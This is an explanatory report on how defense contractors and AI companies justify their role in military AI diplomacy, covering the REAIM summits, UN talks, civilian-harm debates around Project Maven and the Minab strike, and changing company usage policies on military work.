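# How defense contractors and tech firms justify their role in military AI diplomacy

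## How companies take part in military AI diplomacy

Military AI diplomacy consists of talks in which states seek common norms for the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces. Most of these talks take place at the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits and at the United Nations, where the General Assembly took up the subject in 2024. Governments make the decisions in both places, but they also admit researchers, campaigners and companies, including some that sell the technology under discussion. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the American data-analysis firm Palantir, spoke at the 2023 summit. Microsoft sent the UN Secretary-General a paper with its views. Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, has an interest in the same rules, as do Google and OpenAI, whose general-purpose models now have military customers. Companies defend their part in the talks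 on several grounds, while critics suspect regulatory capture, in which the industry steers the rules to serve its own interests rather than the public's.

### The technology and the law

Weapons are only part of military AI. States also listed logistics, predictive maintenance, procurement, training, the analysis of surveillance data and the detection of cyber intrusions in their replies to a UN consultation, which Secretary-General António Guterres summarised in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025). Decision-support systems, which are closer to combat, analyse data and suggest targets or actions to a human, who decides. But once someone has activated an autonomous weapon system, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

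The line between software that suggests and software that decides is less clear than the definitions suggest. US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. Maven counts as decision support because a person still has to approve any strike it proposes, yet *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) lists it among "automatic targeting systems". States have also told the UN they worry that operators will trust the software too much and have too little time to question it.

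Governments also disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes the dispute in the expert group that has discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2017. India, Japan and Singapore want the term to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets. Most other states think that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that making identification a separate condition would narrow the category. The three countries reply that without this condition the group would end up discussing guided missiles. Bruun and colleagues attribute the dispute to states' interests in how much a future agreement should cover. Manufacturers presumably care about the definition too, since it determines which of their products a treaty would cover.

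International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies to every weapon. The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, such as verifying targets and choosing means that spare civilians. Many states add that governments should review the legality of new weapons before using them. None of this prohibits AI as such. Some states told the UN that AI could help armies meet these duties by making them more aware of the civilian surroundings, while others feared that it could lead to indiscriminate force and make it unclear who is responsible for an unlawful strike.

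How much human involvement the law requires remains unsettled. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross hold that humanitarian law already implicitly requires human control and judgment. The United States regards them as useful guidance on how to comply, with no legal force of their own. Most states have accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which obscures this disagreement. The answer matters to suppliers because, if control is a legal requirement, a targeting interface that gives the operator only a few seconds to react may be unlawful to use, however accurate it is.

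### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands started the REAIM summits with South Korea as co-organiser, partly to widen a debate that had focused on autonomous weapons. Each summit has ended with a non-binding outcome document that countries can endorse.

| Summit | Outcome document | States endorsing | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | yes | yes |
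| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | more than 60 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, 45 later | no | no |

The REAIM summit in The Hague set the pattern for how companies take part. About 2,000 people attended, and the programme had two tracks, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. About 25 panels were open to the public, and their speakers included people from industry. The governmental track produced the Call to Action and included a closed meeting of 80 states on the second day, many of them represented by ministers. While preparing the substance of the summit, the Dutch government had also held regional consultations with states and separate exchanges with companies.

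The companies behind the Future Combat Air System, Europe's largest defence project, set up an expert commission on the responsible use of technology that included civil society. Just Security contrasted these companies with firms that produce and sell with no apparent concern for transparency or ethics.

Support had fallen by the A Coruña summit, where 35 of the 85 states attending had endorsed the Pathways to Action by the close. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, put the number at 40 three weeks later, and the official list, the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration*, has since grown to 45. The Pathways to Action was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China endorsed. RSIS blamed lost momentum after a postponement, as well as worsening relations between Washington and Beijing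 and between Washington and Europe. It thought the series could continue because the middle powers that founded it could keep it going. Kenya has since offered to host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

The Pathways to Action describes REAIM as "a State-led, multistakeholder initiative". It invites states, industry, academia and civil society to test systems thoroughly, keep audit trails, and make sure that decision-support systems "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The endorsing states also promise to work with their national industries, and they ask companies to address design problems in the interfaces between operators and machines. But only states endorse the text, so a company can speak in favour of it, or build its products to match, without signing a commitment it could later be held to. By contrast, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft,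 signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a general declaration on AI from November 2026, alongside six states, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

### The United Nations track

Russia has never been invited to a REAIM summit, and many states from the global south have stayed away. The UN is open to every state. On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain, with the Netherlands and South Korea again as sponsors. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to gather views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons, and to invite industry to contribute along with civil society and scientists.

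Guterres published the result, report A/80/78, in June 2025. He wrote that outside input mattered especially for AI because the private sector drives most of the innovation and much of the expertise lies outside government. Many states agreed that future talks should include industry, some on the condition that decision-making remain "the sole prerogative of States". Guterres recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI.

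The Assembly took the smaller step of setting up three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva. It adopted the measure, Resolution 80/58, on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, which had voted for the 2024 resolution, voted against this one, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US delegation's explanation of its vote, which warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

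Firms took part in the exchanges, which ran from 15 to 17 June 2026, but the United States did not attend. Klare reported that participants discussed measures from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary pledges, and agreed on little beyond the value of further talks. Russia rejected any binding measure. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, most states wanted a new UN process open to every country, and many saw an open-ended working group as the obvious form for it. China supported a new process and used the American absence to accuse Washington of weak oversight of its AI companies.

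The First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament body, was next to decide. At its October 2026 session, it was due to receive a factual summary of the Geneva meeting and could in theory have launched a working group, but it is unclear whether it did. The sponsors had a reason to wait, because a treaty conference would not take up the future of the expert group on autonomous weapons until November. A large majority of states still backed a resolution on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the count for a vote that apparently took place that autumn.

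The November talks ended in a compromise. States agreed to develop regulations for autonomous weapons by 2028, but Russian opposition weakened the text and rights groups had wanted more, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). As of early December 2026, the diplomacy that companies are taking part in has produced principles, reports and meetings, but no binding rule on military AI.

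### What a seat consists of

"Having a seat at the table" can mean anything from ten minutes on a panel to a share in writing the guidance.

Companies take part most visibly by speaking. Karp spoke at The Hague, and three companies had speaking slots at the Geneva exchanges. In April 2026 Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, wrote to academia, civil society and industry that the Geneva meeting was open to their "full participation", though representatives without a UN pass had to register. The resolution, as quoted in Nakamitsu (2026), places industry under civil society, so arms manufacturers were admitted on the same terms as groups campaigning to ban their products. Participants had limited power, however, because the meeting had no text to negotiate and nothing to adopt.

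*Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications* (2026), an agenda from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists Michael Karimian, Microsoft's director of digital diplomacy, to introduce the session on design, development and testing. It also lists Arif Furkan Mendi of HAVELSAN, a Turkish defence company, for the session on current trends, and Rahul Singh of the Indian drone maker ideaForge for the session on sale, procurement and decommissioning. UNODA chose a Red Cross lawyer and an academic for the session on deployment and use, where questions about targeting and human control belong. On the last day, it invited industry to present cases in which AI had strengthened international peace and security, which gave companies little encouragement to discuss failures. The United Nations also held a lunchtime event on the role of industry,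 *Private Actors, Public Stakes* (2026).

Nobody from Palantir, Anduril, Google or OpenAI was on the list of speakers, though the agenda would not show whether their staff attended or spoke from the floor. Two of the three scheduled companies came from Türkiye and India, so a few American firms do not dominate every meeting.

Written submissions leave a more lasting record. The annexes to Guterres's report reproduce replies from 31 states, twelve civil society groups and one company, Microsoft, whose recommendations included clear international norms and flexible regulation. The summary at the front of the report draws only on the states' replies, so Microsoft's text was published but did not shape the account of governments' views. Other companies may also have written, since the annexes include only submissions received by 11 April 2025. UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military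 domain* directs readers to a separate library for later ones.

Expert commissions offer another way to influence the talks. The Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) at the 2023 summit to write guidance for governments and others. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank, runs its secretariat. The commission published its *Strategic Guidance Report* (GC REAIM, 2025) in September 2025, and five commissioners presented it at A Coruña (HCSS, 2026). Neither HCSS nor Bruun and colleagues name the commissioners' employers, so these sources don't show whether companies have had seats on the commission.

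States took up two of its five core recommendations, those on legal and ethical principles and on human responsibility, according to RSIS. They left out a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

Companies can also take part by funding research and discussions. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which advises states on military AI, depends on voluntary contributions. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications* (2025) acknowledges Microsoft and seven governments as supporters of the programme that produced the study. Microsoft also partnered with UNIDIR to set up a roundtable on AI, security and ethics, according to Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation*. Funders help decide whether such discussions take place, which panel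 speakers cannot do, but this does not mean they write the findings.

Companies come closest to rule-making when they help draft guidance. In the Pathways to Action, states called on future hosts to strengthen links with industry with the aim of "jointly translating principles into practical recommendations and guidance". Such work began at the same summit, where UN representatives gave the go-ahead for a catalogue of voluntary measures for the AI industry, as heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* reported. Only governments can endorse the principles, but they have asked companies to help write the guidance on what those principles mean for a product.

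## The arguments companies give for taking part

Companies rarely explain in one place why they belong in these talks. Karp spoke to delegates at The Hague and Microsoft wrote to the UN, but Palantir and Anduril gave fuller explanations to legislators in London and Washington, whose questions were mostly about defence policy and procurement. Four arguments recur: that companies know what the systems can do, that their design choices determine how much control humans have, that AI can spare civilians, and that democracies have rivals who will not wait. Some of these are mainly reasons for armies to buy AI, and do not by themselves justify giving the sellers a part in talks about limiting it.

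### Knowledge of the systems

Palantir argues that firms that supply armies learn from experience what their software can and can't do, so policymakers who listen to them are more likely to write rules for the technology that exists. Its *Submission to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023) calls the company's practical approach "a safeguard against much of the confusion and hype" in discussions of advanced technology, and invites the committee to watch live demonstrations. Palantir could also cite the use of its software in a current war. Sterling and van den Berg reported for Reuters that Karp had said the company was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine".

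Palantir's submission does include some useful cautions about the technology. Engineers normally fix a model's parameters after training and change them only in an update, although the term "machine learning" suggests a system that keeps learning on the battlefield. A model that works in one environment may also fail in another. Palantir called this brittleness and warned that it is sometimes deliberately misrepresented for commercial benefit. The company also doubted that anyone could build a general-purpose autonomous weapon that complied with humanitarian law. Even a weapon limited to attacking tanks in certain weather and terrain might prove unfit for use after years of development.

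Palantir sells software that leaves the final decision to a person, so its doubts about full autonomy also favour its product. The doubts may still be correct, but a committee can't tell from the testimony alone whether they reflect engineering judgment or marketing.

Governments can also find expertise elsewhere. A professor of strategy and a researcher from the think tank RAND Europe gave evidence to the Lords committee alongside Palantir's witness. Palantir itself wrote that "there is no substitute for the Armed Forces having their own internal AI expertise", partly because they need it to hold suppliers accountable. An army will struggle to hold a supplier accountable if it relies on that supplier to explain the product.

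The same submission offers the reply that most of the experts work in industry. Palantir said that the British armed forces struggle to recruit them because of low pay and inflexible careers. Until that changes, governments will need outside help, but they can learn much about a product without relying on its maker's description. Phil Morris, Palantir's head of defence AI in the UK, told MPs that the Ministry of Defence could compare rival models in thousands of scenarios without seeing their source code (House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee, *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence*, 2024). Suppliers would presumably still know things that such tests miss, such as how a system behaved in a particular operation. Governments therefore have good reason to call them as witnesses, but can do so without having them help draft the rules.

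### Design choices made before deployment

International texts call for human control or judgment, but engineers decide what an operator sees and can do. Courtney Bowman, Palantir's global director of privacy and civil liberties, told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that working out when a human should step in is "often glossed over when we go too high in the discussion" (*Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, 2023).

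Palantir's written evidence describes design choices that can affect human control over military AI. An army that fears a nuclear first strike would rather have false alarms than miss a real attack, so engineers may tune a system to err toward false alarms. An operator then has to identify them. The interface might show the operator only the system's conclusion, or it might add a measure of confidence and the underlying data, and even require the operator to examine the data before continuing. Engineers can also build in a manual override, or a mode that works with the AI switched off. If choices like these determine whether human control is real, people writing norms for it need advice from the engineers who make those choices.

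This is a better argument for including companies than general expertise, since a rule about interfaces could easily be unworkable if no interface designer had seen it. However, it assumes that designers know what happens to their systems in use. At The Hague, Karp supported the principle that companies must be able to explain and verify how their technology has been used, which makes that assumption testable. His example was an AI-assisted decision to strike enemy soldiers close to a school or hospital. Investigators would need to know which data sources had fed the decision and be able to break it down afterwards. Karp wanted the law to require this and thought purchasing rules mattered even more.

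Three years later, another supplier could not meet that standard. Maven's AI tools include Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. On 28 February 2026, a missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, telling Bloomberg, "We don't know exactly how these models were used," according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). He nevertheless thought the strike had followed Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision. Amnesty International USA quotes him as saying that "a human made that final call, not Claude".

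The Next Web found these statements hard to reconcile, because someone who doesn't know how a model was used can't know whether the user followed a principle. Amodei may have been relying on Maven's normal process, which requires a person to approve each strike. That inference would be reasonable, but it falls short of the verification Karp described. However, Anthropic supplies only one component, and the Pentagon or Palantir may hold records that trace the decision. Amodei's ignorance therefore doesn't prove that Maven lacks the architecture Karp wanted, but it shows that a developer can be unable to report how its own model was used, which limits what it can tell diplomats about human control in practice.

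Palantir's position on responsibility has also shifted in emphasis. In 2023 the company wrote that "a great deal of responsibility will, and should, rest with the engineers", although it too described the operators as the accountable decision-makers. In 2026 Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for the UK and Europe, told the BBC in an interview republished by MyJoyOnline that responsibility for how Maven's output is used must always remain "with the military organisation". These positions are compatible, since a commander can answer for an attack and an engineer for a product. But a company that says it should be heard because its design choices matter is in an awkward position if it then assigns responsibility for the results entirely to its customer.

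The customer may also control more of the design than the argument assumes. Rozouvan reported in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, after talking to company representatives in May 2026, that parts of the platform behind Maven can be automated to the point where an operator approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. Palantir's UK defence lead said that a human stays in the loop but that the system can be adapted to what a military requires. If militaries can choose how much the operator does, norms on human control have to bind them, regardless of what the designers intended.

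US Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, an average of one every 86 seconds. Teams work in parallel, and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before, so the figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a decision. But it explains why Jack Shanahan worries about the number of targets. Shanahan, a retired general, created Project Maven, the Pentagon programme from which the system grew. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked at a Stanford workshop.

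### Protection of civilians

Microsoft made the humanitarian case in its 2025 submission to the United Nations. It argued that the duties of distinction and proportionality depend on good information, which AI can improve, so responsible use of AI should lead to fewer civilian deaths. It wrote that AI "should improve the accuracy and effectiveness of targeting processes". Palantir CEO Alex Karp made a similar claim to US senators in December 2023, and added that AI could strengthen investigations into possible violations after an attack. Palantir has since made civilian protection the focus of a new pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

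The word "should" in Microsoft's submission could express a prediction or a demand. Microsoft cites no figures to support either reading, though it acknowledges that biased data and rapid automated decisions could cause harm.

The Minab strike, on the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, is the hardest case for this argument. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the weapon was probably an American-made Tomahawk missile. The strike killed at least 120 children. An early report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the total number of dead at 175 or more. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission later counted 157 and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime.

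Accounts of AI's role come mainly from unnamed officials. EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Bloomberg also spoke to officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the Trump administration, summarises those findings, but its headline goes well beyond them. In the opinion of retired general David Petraeus, a human made the final decision.

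Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Outsiders can't check this because the Pentagon has not released the review that contains the evidence. In March, Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026), and a Senate committee voted to restrict the defence secretary's travel budget until he released them. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

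Even if the denial is true, it may do little to support the protection argument. If the military's record of a building is years out of date, software can process that record exactly as designed and recommend a school as a target. Palantir told the Lords in 2023 that any test of such technology has to consider the hardware, software, operators and surrounding procedures together. By that standard, an assessment of Minab has to cover both whether the software malfunctioned and whether the whole arrangement, including the old imagery and the reduced staff, made it more likely that someone would notice the children.

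One strike can't settle a claim about averages, however. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) looked for a broader effect in Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. The figures come from Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) lists them for the two years on either side of that date.

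| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. But the rate also rose, and it should have fallen if the protection argument were right.

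Shabibi does not conclude that AI caused the rise. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer required near certainty. The number of strikes that used Maven remains classified, as Shabibi notes in *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version of the article on Airwars' site. The software was also an early version. So the data don't support the claim that AI reduced harm, and they can't establish that AI increased it.

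Better detection does not always protect people, as an incident in Syria in 2019 illustrates. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle but gave the commander no information about whether its passengers were civilians.

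Better evidence is possible in principle. Keith Dear, a former intelligence officer who worked for the technology company Fujitsu but spoke in a personal capacity, suggested to the Lords committee that armies measure how often people make targeting errors in a simulator and then give machines the same test. If the machines made fewer errors, Dear argued, it would be unethical not to delegate to them. The test would not account for the effect of speed, however. If machines cut an army's error rate by a third but let it carry out twice as many strikes, the army would still kill more civilians.

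At the 2023 REAIM summit, Agnès Callamard, the secretary general of Amnesty International, objected to the assumption that military AI would be used responsibly. "You are creating a technology that can encode biases," she said on a panel with a Lockheed Martin executive, and she warned against imagining that only good people would use it (Capelouto, 2023, *AI and the military*). Companies can reply that these risks are why norms are needed, and Microsoft does ask for them in its submission. But a company that asks to be heard because its products protect civilians should be able to provide evidence that they do, and Microsoft's submission included none.

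### Rivalry and duty

Karp's speech at The Hague was mostly about winning. He said the war in Ukraine had turned AI from a "highly erudite ethics discussion" into a practical matter, because the ability to find and use the right technology would decide the outcome on the battlefield. He added that the West had to realise this lesson was "completely understood by China and Russia", and that governments should look at how much of their defence budgets went to AI. However, China endorsed the Call to Action at the same summit.

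In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Karp (2023) told US senators that adversaries would not pause, and that if America and its allies did not lead in both developing and governing AI, they would. He argued that technology companies have a duty to help defend the country because they owe their success to its markets, capital and talent. He also wanted the people closest to each industry to have the means to create its regulatory standards.

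*The Technological Republic* (2025), which Karp wrote with his Palantir colleague Nicholas Zamiska, criticizes Silicon Valley's engineers for failing in this duty by devoting themselves to consumer products and neglecting the state that had made their industry possible. Karp and Zamiska argue that other countries will build AI weapons whether or not Americans do, so the engineers should help their own side build them first.

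If all of this is correct, it gives a government good reason to buy Palantir's software, but it is much less clear that it gives diplomats a reason to consult Palantir about restraint. Most of Karp's recommendations to the Senate were about purchasing. He wanted the Pentagon to raise AI spending from about 0.2% of its budget ($1.8 billion) to 1% ($8.4 billion), and he wanted Congress to require it to buy commercial AI software where a suitable product existed. Someone who expects rivals to exploit every limit also has a motive to keep the limits weak.

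One possible reply is that rival states have the most to gain from mutual limits. A government considering such limits needs to know what it would be giving up, and suppliers can help it work that out. Karp's point about governance also applies to diplomacy, but as an argument for governments to attend the talks, because other states will write the norms if democracies stay out. Since he made it, the United States has declined to endorse the Pathways to Action and missed the Geneva exchanges. A company can't make up for its government's absence, because only states can adopt the norms.

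Anduril makes a similar case but puts more emphasis on cost and risk to soldiers. Richard Drake, who runs its British business, told the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee in February 2024 that the UK's forces were smaller than they used to be and that AI could give them "more mass" for less money. He said machines could also take over dull, dirty and dangerous jobs. He acknowledged the commercial motive too: "People want to make money from this; we are companies, we are a business." These answers do not address what a treaty should permit, but the MPs had asked about procurement.

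In a 2024 talk, Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, asked where the moral high ground was in a landmine that can't tell a school bus full of children from a Russian tank, as TechCrunch reported in *Silicon Valley is debating if AI weapons should be allowed to decide to kill* (2024). Armies have long used weapons that go off without a human decision, and a weapon that can recognise its target may be less cruel than one that can't. A ban on autonomous weapons that ignored this could leave armies with the worse option.

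Diplomats would have to answer that point, whoever raised it. But the comparison is with one of the least discriminating weapons, and a soldier who can see the bus may do better than either device. States have also responded to mines that can't discriminate by banning the anti-personnel kind in the 1997 Ottawa Convention.

### Engagement instead of withdrawal

In October 2018, Microsoft had just bid for JEDI, a project to rebuild the Pentagon's computing infrastructure, and technology workers were protesting against military contracts. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the people who defend the country deserved the company's support and that Microsoft wanted to help answer the new ethical questions AI raised about warfare. If Microsoft left the military market, he wrote in *Microsoft response* (2018), it would have less chance to influence the public debate about using new technologies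 responsibly. Employees who objected could ask to move to other work.

Google's experience with Project Maven gives some support to the argument that companies lose influence by withdrawing. Google left the project after protests over its part in AI targeting, and Palantir took over the work. The programme continued, and Google no longer had a say in how it developed.

But Smith was writing about public debate, which people can join without selling anything to an army. Callamard spoke at The Hague, and the UN printed campaigners' submissions alongside Microsoft's. Staying in the market gives a supplier access to its customer. The supplier can argue with a defence ministry over a contract or a product's design, which campaigners usually can't do, but it doesn't need a place in the international talks for that.

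## Company rules on military use and how far they bind

Companies also cite their own rules as evidence that they are responsible participants. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all limited what customers may do with their technology. A delegate could reasonably take such limits more seriously than a speech, because a company can lose business over them. But a company can rewrite its own rules, and a powerful customer can refuse to accept them. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Such a provision, also called an "any lawful purpose" clause, lets a government use a model for anything the law allows, regardless of the supplier's policy.

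| Company and date | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Ban on "military and warfare" uses | Ban on using the service to "develop or use weapons" |
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons whose "principal purpose" is to injure people | No list of excluded uses |
| Microsoft, September 2025 | No mass surveillance of civilians | Same rule, now enforced against an Israeli military unit |
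| OpenAI, February 2026 | No contract for classified work | "All lawful purposes", with stated limits |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | Same limits, and a Pentagon ban on Anthropic |

### Google

Google's rules began with a staff protest over Project Maven, for which the company had developed AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018, and dozens resigned in May, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. In June Google published its AI Principles, which excluded weapons, technology likely to cause overall harm, surveillance that violated international norms, and anything that went against international law and human rights.

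The pledge still allowed a good deal of military work. Google said it would continue to help armed forces with cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. Its ban on weapons covered technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, which arguably left room for software that finds targets but also has other uses. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would comply with its principles. But in 2022, with the pledge still in force, it won a share of JEDI's successor, a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion across four companies.

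In February 2025 Google removed its list of excluded uses. In the new text, Google promises human oversight and due diligence in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". In Google's *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, justified the change by citing a global competition for AI leadership and arguing that "democracies should lead in AI development". They also argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025) and that companies could now consult common standards from bodies such as the G7.

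The point about leadership explains the deletion only if democracies have to lead in weapons too. The common standards don't explain it either. Google based its progress report on a risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency. That framework is a general guide to managing AI risks and doesn't cover whether a company should build a targeting system.

The effect on contracts became clearer in April 2026, when the press reported that Google had agreed to supply AI for classified Pentagon work. The reported terms include an "any lawful purpose" clause and give Google no veto over how the military uses its models. Employees again protested by letter, but this time the company kept the contract. After an ethics review, it did withdraw from a contest to develop drone swarms. If the review was the reason, Google still turns down some weapons work. However, outsiders no longer have a published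 list to check its decisions against.

### OpenAI

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and, as a separate item, "military and warfare". OpenAI then dropped the military item and told users not to harm people or "develop or use weapons". It said some national security work fitted its mission, such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. This is a fair objection to the old wording, which would have excluded even a military hospital.

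In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril on systems that detect and respond to hostile drones. Both companies presented the work as defensive, and stopping an attack drone can save lives. But OpenAI's revised policy also forbade users to "destroy property", and most anti-drone systems destroy drones. OpenAI evidently thought the policy allowed defensive uses, and nobody outside the company has the authority to overrule its interpretation.

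OpenAI went further on 27 February 2026, when it agreed to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified systems. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no direction of autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. The post also reproduces parts of the contract, so readers can compare them with the red lines.

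The contract permits use for "all lawful purposes". It bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", which is narrower than the red line. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't forbid autonomous weapons. The US government doesn't regard human control as a legal requirement either, so the clause may prohibit very little.

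OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text gives a date for the Pentagon directive on testing autonomous systems but none in the clause on human control, although an unpublished part of the contract may supply one.

The wording on surveillance became stricter within days. The original contract ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI announced an addition barring the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance, even with personal data bought from commercial brokers. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. These limits protect Americans but offer no comparable protection to people in the other countries that take part in military AI diplomacy.

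OpenAI relies on engineering as well as wording. It runs the models in the cloud, controls the safety software around them, and has security-cleared staff working alongside the government. The company says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses the red lines. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device, which the agreement doesn't allow. That is plausible for a drone that has to work without a data link. But a weapon with a data link could in principle receive its targets from a model in a data centre, so the safety software and the staff would have to catch that use.

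### Anthropic

Anthropic had also relaxed its rules for the military. By January 2026, its usage policy for Pentagon work permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million while both prohibitions were in force.

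In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough on surveillance, because existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. On autonomous weapons, it said Claude was not reliable enough. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, published on 26 February 2026, Amodei wrote that such weapons need guardrails "which don't exist today". He added that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research on reliability. The weapons limit was therefore a judgment about current technology, which Anthropic could revise later.

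Hegseth had met Amodei two days earlier. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The judge later noted that the threat to use the Act treated the company as essential to national security. Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

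The Pentagon's main argument was about control during military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic had sought an approval role in operational decisions. He later said that, at a meeting in December 2025, its leaders had told officials that officers would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If they proposed this, a commander would have good reason to refuse. Anthropic maintains that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas". Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that it had tried to restrict operational decisions except through the usage policy.

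Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing that policy. Lin's order describes it as "a purely contractual limit" because the company can't see the Pentagon's prompts and can't change or shut down a model after delivery. This helps explain why Amodei did not know what part Claude had played in the Minab strike, which took place the day after Trump's order, during the phase-out. Claude could have been used there without breaking the policy, which allowed AI to help with targeting if a human made the decision.

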